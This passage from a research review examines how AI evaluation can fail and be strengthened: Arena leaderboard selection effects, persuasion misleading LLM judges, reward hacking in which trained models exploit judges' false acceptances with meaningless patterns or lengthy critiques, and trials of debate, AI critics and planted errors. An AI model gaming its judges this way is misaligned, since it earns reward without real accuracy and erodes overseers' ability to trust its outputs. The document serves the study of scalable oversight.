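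Models gain votes for whatever visitors like. Suppose two models are equally accurate, but 20% of voters always choose the longer answer and the rest split evenly. The wordier model wins 60% of the votes and ends up 70 points ahead. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that models can overfit to the formats and topics popular on the site.

Surge AI disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it examined, though the company sells human-labeled data and so has an interest in criticising free votes. It also describes a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick that replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis when asked for the time. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the version that took second place in April 2025 was apparently "optimized for conversationality" and differed from the one available to users. These examples don't measure how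 much style and length matter, and Surge's own verdicts are opinions too.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies could use the site to their advantage without dishonest votes, which coordinated voting requires. Some companies used voters as the judge in best-of-N selection, testing many private versions of a model and publishing a score only for the one they released. Meta tested 27 private versions in the weeks before Llama 4.

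The researchers entered two identical copies of one model to see how much luck could affect the scores. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The margin of error for the identical copies was about 21 points either way. With a margin that wide, the highest-scoring of 27 identical models would appear about 22 points better than it was.

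The study also found that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received about 30%. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

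Arena replied that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows, under a policy it had published in March 2024. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. It estimated that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks to zero as new visitors vote on the released model. It also objected that the training result is weak evidence about human votes, because an LLM judge grades ArenaHard. Still, it promised that whenever a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

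The programmer Simon Willison complained that the site's first responses avoided the main issue, which was that companies could choose among dozens of versions and hide the other scores. The later reply does address the statistics, and it is right that new votes remove a gain due to luck. But if a company picks the version whose style voters like most, new visitors will probably like it too, so its score will stay high whether or not its answers are more accurate.

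### Persuading an LLM judge

Wording can sway LLM judges, even though they do not get tired or fear angry colleagues. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave 14 LLM judges mathematical solutions with deliberate errors and added persuasive remarks unrelated to the mathematics. The remarks often raised the marks given to these wrong solutions. Appeals to consistency with the judge's earlier verdicts had the strongest effect, while appeals to pity mostly failed. Larger models were not clearly more resistant.

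The effects were small. The largest increase for the judges reported in detail was 8%, from 3.88 to 4.19 on a five-point scale. These judges are all old models now, and they gave the faulty solutions fairly high marks even without persuasion.

A newer experiment suggests that an explanation can mislead judges without being written to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 LLM judges on answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans. The researchers changed only the explanation that came with each answer. Without an explanation, the judges accepted 57.6% of wrong answers and 76.7% of correct ones on average. With an ordinary, plausible explanation, they accepted 70.3% of wrong answers and 87.4% of correct ones. Arguments written to be persuasive worked about as well as ordinary explanations.

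In signal detection terms, the judges' threshold moved towards acceptance by about 0.4 standard deviations, with no clear change in their average ability to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They accepted more wrong answers but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

Explanations misled the judges only when they fit the answer. Empty phrases made the judges slightly stricter, and explanations taken from another question made them much stricter. Unlike the other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation, though explanations did mislead Luna on a second set of questions. Telling judges to be careful, or to solve the problem themselves first, gave limited protection that varied by model.

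People react similarly in some respects. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, wrong advice persuaded people more when it came with a conversation than as a bare hint. This similarity doesn't prove that LLM judges learned the weakness from human ratings, because they may have learned it from ordinary text, in which answers with good explanations are usually right.

### Which errors training finds

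LLM judges also accept things that few people would, such as meaningless strings of characters in place of an answer. A model trained against such a judge can learn to produce them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, asked whether one can predict which of a judge's errors a model will exploit first. Their prediction multiplies two rates:

exposure = how often the model produces a pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it.

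Suppose a model writes 256 answers per training step. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about three undeserved rewards per step, while one that appears in 0.5% and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about one. The model should learn the more common pattern first, even though the judge is better at rejecting it.

The researchers tested this with 14 patterns and seven LLM judges. The model exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main training runs, and each time it started with the pattern that had the highest exposure. The judge's false acceptance rate alone would have correctly predicted the first pattern in only six of those 12 runs. In some runs, the model later shifted to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

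The model exploited the judge only on hard problems. The training method compares each answer with others to the same problem. When the model rarely finds the solution, a wrong answer that fools the judge may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, whereas on easy problems such an answer competes with correct ones.

A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, yet models exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was less accurate, at 93.3%, but was exploited in only one run because it accepted the meaningless patterns less often.

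The experiment used small models and only automatic judges, and the researchers had to add the patterns in earlier training because the original model almost never produced them. If the same rule holds for human raters, a mild bias toward something models write all the time, such as a confident tone, could do more damage at first than a severe bias toward something they rarely write.

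## What makes a human judge more reliable

A reviewer who approves the faulty leap-year function has usually not thought of 1900. An AI system rewarded for proving the function wrong has a reason to name that year, and the reviewer then has only one case to check. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges.

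The argument for debate assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", as *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) puts it. Someone defending a wrong answer has to keep every statement consistent with the others and with the evidence, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. If that is so, the best way to win is to defend the truth, and training AI systems to win debates also trains them to be honest.

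A debater might build an argument so complicated that neither the opponent nor the judge can find the flaw in time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, in *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate*, look for rules that would guarantee correct verdicts when debaters break a hard problem into simpler ones. An opponent can also win by raising a plausible objection to a correct answer.

### Trials of debate with human judges

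Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, most of them from New York University's debate team, to debate and judge questions about short stories. The judge saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argued for a single answer. That answer was wrong half the time.

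Judges chose the right answer more often after debates than after consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter. But when GPT-4 replaced the debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found an advantage for debate with a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and used the most persuasive one.

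Best-of-N selection can exploit a judge's errors. In tests with LLM judges, selecting for persuasive arguments lowered judges' accuracy in consultancy and raised it in debate. Selection helped both debaters, but helped the one with the right answer more.

In both trials the judges lacked the story, so debate may have helped mainly by bringing them evidence. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026) note that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can see the passage. Two later trials used factual claims instead of hidden texts. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. Carro, Mester and colleagues (*Humans Correct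 Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, 2026) tested 507 people on little-known facts about science and technology. About half started with a mistaken belief about the topic.

| Trial | Accuracy before or without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | – | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61.4% (consultancy), 63.2% (debate) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
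| Carro and colleagues | 51.3% (consultancy), 41.3% (debate) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Final accuracy was 9 or 10 percentage points higher with debate in all four trials. In the COVID-19 consultancies, judges sided with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right (t = 0.84) and 63% of the time when it was wrong (f = 0.63), according to Rahman and colleagues' figures for each type of session. Their agreement therefore multiplied the odds that the consultant was right by only 1.3. Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancies ended with a switch from a right answer to a wrong one, against 8.6% of debates. For sceptical judges, debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller and could be due to chance.

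The result from Carro and colleagues is less certain than the 16-point rise suggests. The debate group happened to start out less accurate than guessing, which left it more room to improve. Judging from the published percentages, the debate group had about 92 people and the consultancy group about 80, too few to rule out chance as the explanation for the 9-point gap in final accuracy. The researchers also wrote the test statements themselves and did not have experts verify them.

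AI judges did not reliably benefit from the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, possibly by chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. The larger models still scored far above the human judges, probably because they already knew many of the facts. Debate may help most when judges learn something new from it.

None of these trials shows whether debate works when the debaters understand a subject far better than the judge. A group at New York University tried to test this by having people who could not program judge debates about code. According to *nyu code debates update postmortem*, the group stopped after two small pilots because the models defended wrong answers too badly to fool anyone, even in consultancy.

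### Advisers who are usually right

The consultants in these trials were wrong half the time, so copying them was no better than guessing. Real AI advisers are right more often, and people know it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, therefore told participants that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The questions covered law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. The model answered 75% of them correctly, so anyone who copied every answer would have scored 75%.

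In the first study, 192 people questioned a language model about four problems each. Half first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a little like a one-round debate. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, with no significant benefit overall. The arguments did help on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

In the second study, 106 freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. The list did not help (73% with it, 74% without). Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when the answer was wrong.

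Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements. Someone who checks five statements and finds them all true may feel surer of the conclusion, even though the error is in a sixth. Ten people who did the same research without seeing any AI answer scored 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 others, but two did very badly.

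In 2025, the researchers knew of no published trial in which a procedure such as debate had helped human judges more than consulting a leading model that chose its own answer. The 2026 trial by Carro and colleagues does not provide this evidence, because its consultants also had to defend assigned answers.

### Debate in training

Developers could also use debate to produce the verdicts that train a model. Elasky and colleagues tested this in May 2026 on programming problems and logic puzzles, using only models as judges. One model wrote and defended an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was correct.

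Adding the critic improved the verdicts in three of five combinations of models. False acceptance rates fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. This is useful for training because each false acceptance rewards a wrong answer. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added no measurable improvement.

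In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judges also tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. These explanations are tentative because there were only five combinations, and the experiment does not show whether human judges would respond the same way.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on such verdicts. The model wrote solutions to mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged them without seeing the correct answers. When the judge saw only the solution, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, so rewards rose while accuracy fell. When the same model also played a critic rewarded for defeating the solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3%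 when the model was trained on the correct answers.

The critic can learn to exploit the judge too. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to 150 words, but the limit sometimes kept the critic from explaining a real error clearly.

### AI critics

A critic can also help a human judge directly by suggesting where to look, since checking a suspected bug on line 280 is easier than searching 300 lines. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, and people preferred their critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on code with naturally occurring errors. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data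 that human raters had called flawless.

But the critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Human reviewers working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones, so the humans helped mainly by filtering out false alarms.

That filtering becomes harder when errors are rare. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, it flags 40 wrong answers and 190 correct ones, so 83% of its warnings are false. A reviewer who trusts every warning rejects many correct answers, and one who gets used to dismissing warnings loses the critic's help in catching errors. Asking a critic for more detail may make this worse. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models flagged more nonexistent faults in correct code when the instructions also asked for explanations and corrections.

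Newer critics find a large share of planted errors. In November 2026, Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* The best AI system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. For the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A judge who relies on critics can therefore still be misled by a producer who withholds evidence. Combining several critics also combines their false alarms, which the study did not count.

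*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants credited the AI reviews at the AAAI conference with spotting technical mistakes that human referees had overlooked, but also complained that the reviews misread papers.

### Answers written to be checked

Developers can train a model to write answers that are easier to check instead of adding a critic. In a prover–verifier game, a prover model writes solutions and a weaker verifier model judges them. The prover receives little reward for a solution the verifier cannot follow, so training encourages the prover to set out its steps clearly. According to Elasky and colleagues, Kirchner and others (2024) repeatedly trained provers this way to write solutions that a small verifier could evaluate.

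This method targets the kind of tangled code that training for approval produced in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment. The small verifier stands in for a person with limited time, so the method helps people only if they and the verifier find the same things easy to follow. Elasky and colleagues also note that the method is designed to make reasoning readable, not to make conclusions true. If a wrong solution can be made just as readable as a correct one, clarity alone does not lower the false acceptance rate.

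### A verdict before the advice

Asking a judge for her own verdict before she sees any advice is meant to reduce automation bias. It takes longer, because she has to do the whole check herself even when the advice would have been right.

Giving an initial verdict does not reliably protect a judge from bad advice. The judges in the COVID-19 trial all answered first, but when a consultant then argued against a correct answer, they abandoned it in 51% of sessions. The participants in both confirmation bias studies also answered first, and they still moved towards the model's wrong answers. None of these experiments included people who did not answer first, so they cannot show whether doing so helped a little.

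A judge's first verdict, given before seeing a model's advice, may be more useful if the organisation keeps it as separate evidence, because unaided people's errors overlap less with a model's. The organisation can then run another check when the verdict and the advice disagree, although the automatic rules Shi and colleagues tried for settling such disagreements did not work well.

### Feedback and planted errors

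In experiments by Jones and colleagues, feedback given promptly more than halved the success of an always-wrong adviser. In visual search experiments, however, people who received such feedback were even less willing to report rare targets. Feedback also requires someone to know the right answer, and people often ask a judge because nobody does.

Planting known errors avoids that problem and also makes errors more common. If 10 of 1,000 answers are wrong and an organisation adds 50 answers with planted errors, the share of wrong answers rises from 1% to nearly 6%. The experiments on rare targets suggest that this should make judges more willing to reject answers.

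Planted errors also measure the false acceptance rate, but a useful estimate requires many of them. If a judge misses 30 of 100 planted errors, her true rate is probably between 21% and 40%. If she misses 3 of 10, it could be from about 7% to 65%.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. With t = 0.90 and f = 0.56, their approval multiplied the odds that a rating was correct by only 1.6. Recognising an error did not always change what they did. They revised their own ratings after seeing 21% of the planted errors and 17% of the correct AI ratings.

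That study planted errors to measure judges, as Litvak did to measure AI reviewers. Neither tested whether planting errors keeps people alert over months of work. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially real errors that a model has learned through training to hide.

### Independent second judges

A second judge catches errors that the first one makes at random, but not errors that both judges share. Suppose two judges each accept 80% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, and an answer passes only if both accept it. If their errors are independent, they accept 64% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones, so acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 7.1, compared with 2.7 for one judge. Using two judges doubles the work and rejects more than a third of the correct answers.

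Carro and colleagues combined individual judges' verdicts after a debate into small-panel votes. These votes were right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. Both figures were nearly 20 points higher than before the debate, but most of that gain came from the debate, since individual judges who had seen one were already right about 61% of the time. A majority vote of three fully independent judges of that ability would be right about 66% of the time.

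Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before groups talked and 62.2% after. Panels of identical AI judges did worse when they had to reach a consensus, falling from 49% to 44%. In panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

Judges who read the same advice can also lose their independence. In a very small study by Wang and colleagues, four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original referees had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have anchored all four readers to the same view, so their closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean they were more reliable.

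### Paying for errors found

Many reviewers gain nothing by finding an error and annoy a colleague by reporting it. Paying for each confirmed error would reverse that incentive, but the payment has to account for false alarms. If a reviewer earns R for a real error and pays a fine F for a false alarm, she gains on average by objecting whenever she thinks the probability of an error is above

F / (R + F).

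If a judge earns $9 for reporting a real error and is fined $1 for a false objection, she should object whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 10%. With no fine, she should object to everything. Someone also has to decide which errors are real, and an author could plant errors for a friend to find and share the reward.

Offering judges money for correct answers or good questioning did not clearly make them more accurate in these trials. In the second confirmation bias study, a later group of participants could earn $15 for each correct answer. They scored 74% to 75%, about the same as the earlier group, and their research still made them more confident in wrong AI answers. The researchers had also changed the instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pay. In the first study, the researchers told a random half of the participants about a £6 bonus for questioning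 the model well, which had no significant effect on accuracy.

Michael and colleagues rewarded judges with a place on a leaderboard. A judge's score was

log₂(p) − 0.05 × extra rounds,

where p is the probability she gave to the correct answer. Giving 90% to the right answer scores −0.15, giving it 50% scores −1 and giving it 10% scores −3.3, so a judge does best by reporting her honest uncertainty. The small charge for extra rounds discourages endless debates, but a third of the judges' mistakes came when they ended a debate too early. The trial had no group with a different scoring rule, so the effect of this one is unknown.

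### Giving the searching to a machine

People can also let software do the parts of a check that it does better, such as running tests, looking up references or confirming the steps of a formal proof. In the story debates, software compared every quotation with the text, so judges did not have to wonder whether a debater had made one up.

The clearest trial of this approach comes from debt collection cases in Los Angeles. When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the court can grant a default judgment after checking the paperwork. Court attorneys have about four minutes to review each case, which is about 55 pages long. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 cases the court had approved and found that 4% had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment.

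They then built an assistant that gives a recommendation on each legal requirement and quotes the relevant passage. A program first confirms that the quotation appears in the court filings. The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without the assistant, allowing up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant were right 5.3 percentage points more often and took 26% less time. Errors about the amount owed, which students had to find among pages of records, fell by 62%.

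For the most serious defects, students with the assistant accepted 91% of valid cases and 18% of invalid ones, compared with 82% and 27% without it. That raises t/f from 3.0 to 5.0, but each group reviewed invalid cases only 11 times, so the fall in false acceptances is a difference of one review.

This is a better result than Shi and colleagues found when they gave people AI help. The students sometimes followed wrong recommendations, but they caught most of them, and on six of the seven requirements they were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone. The quotations may be the reason, because checking a quoted date takes seconds while finding it in 55 pages takes much longer. But no group received recommendations without quotations, so the trial doesn't show how much of the result came from the quotations and how much from the assistant's accuracy.

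When a program confirms a quotation, the judge still does not know whether another page contradicts it. In a debate, the opponent has a reason to quote any page that does.
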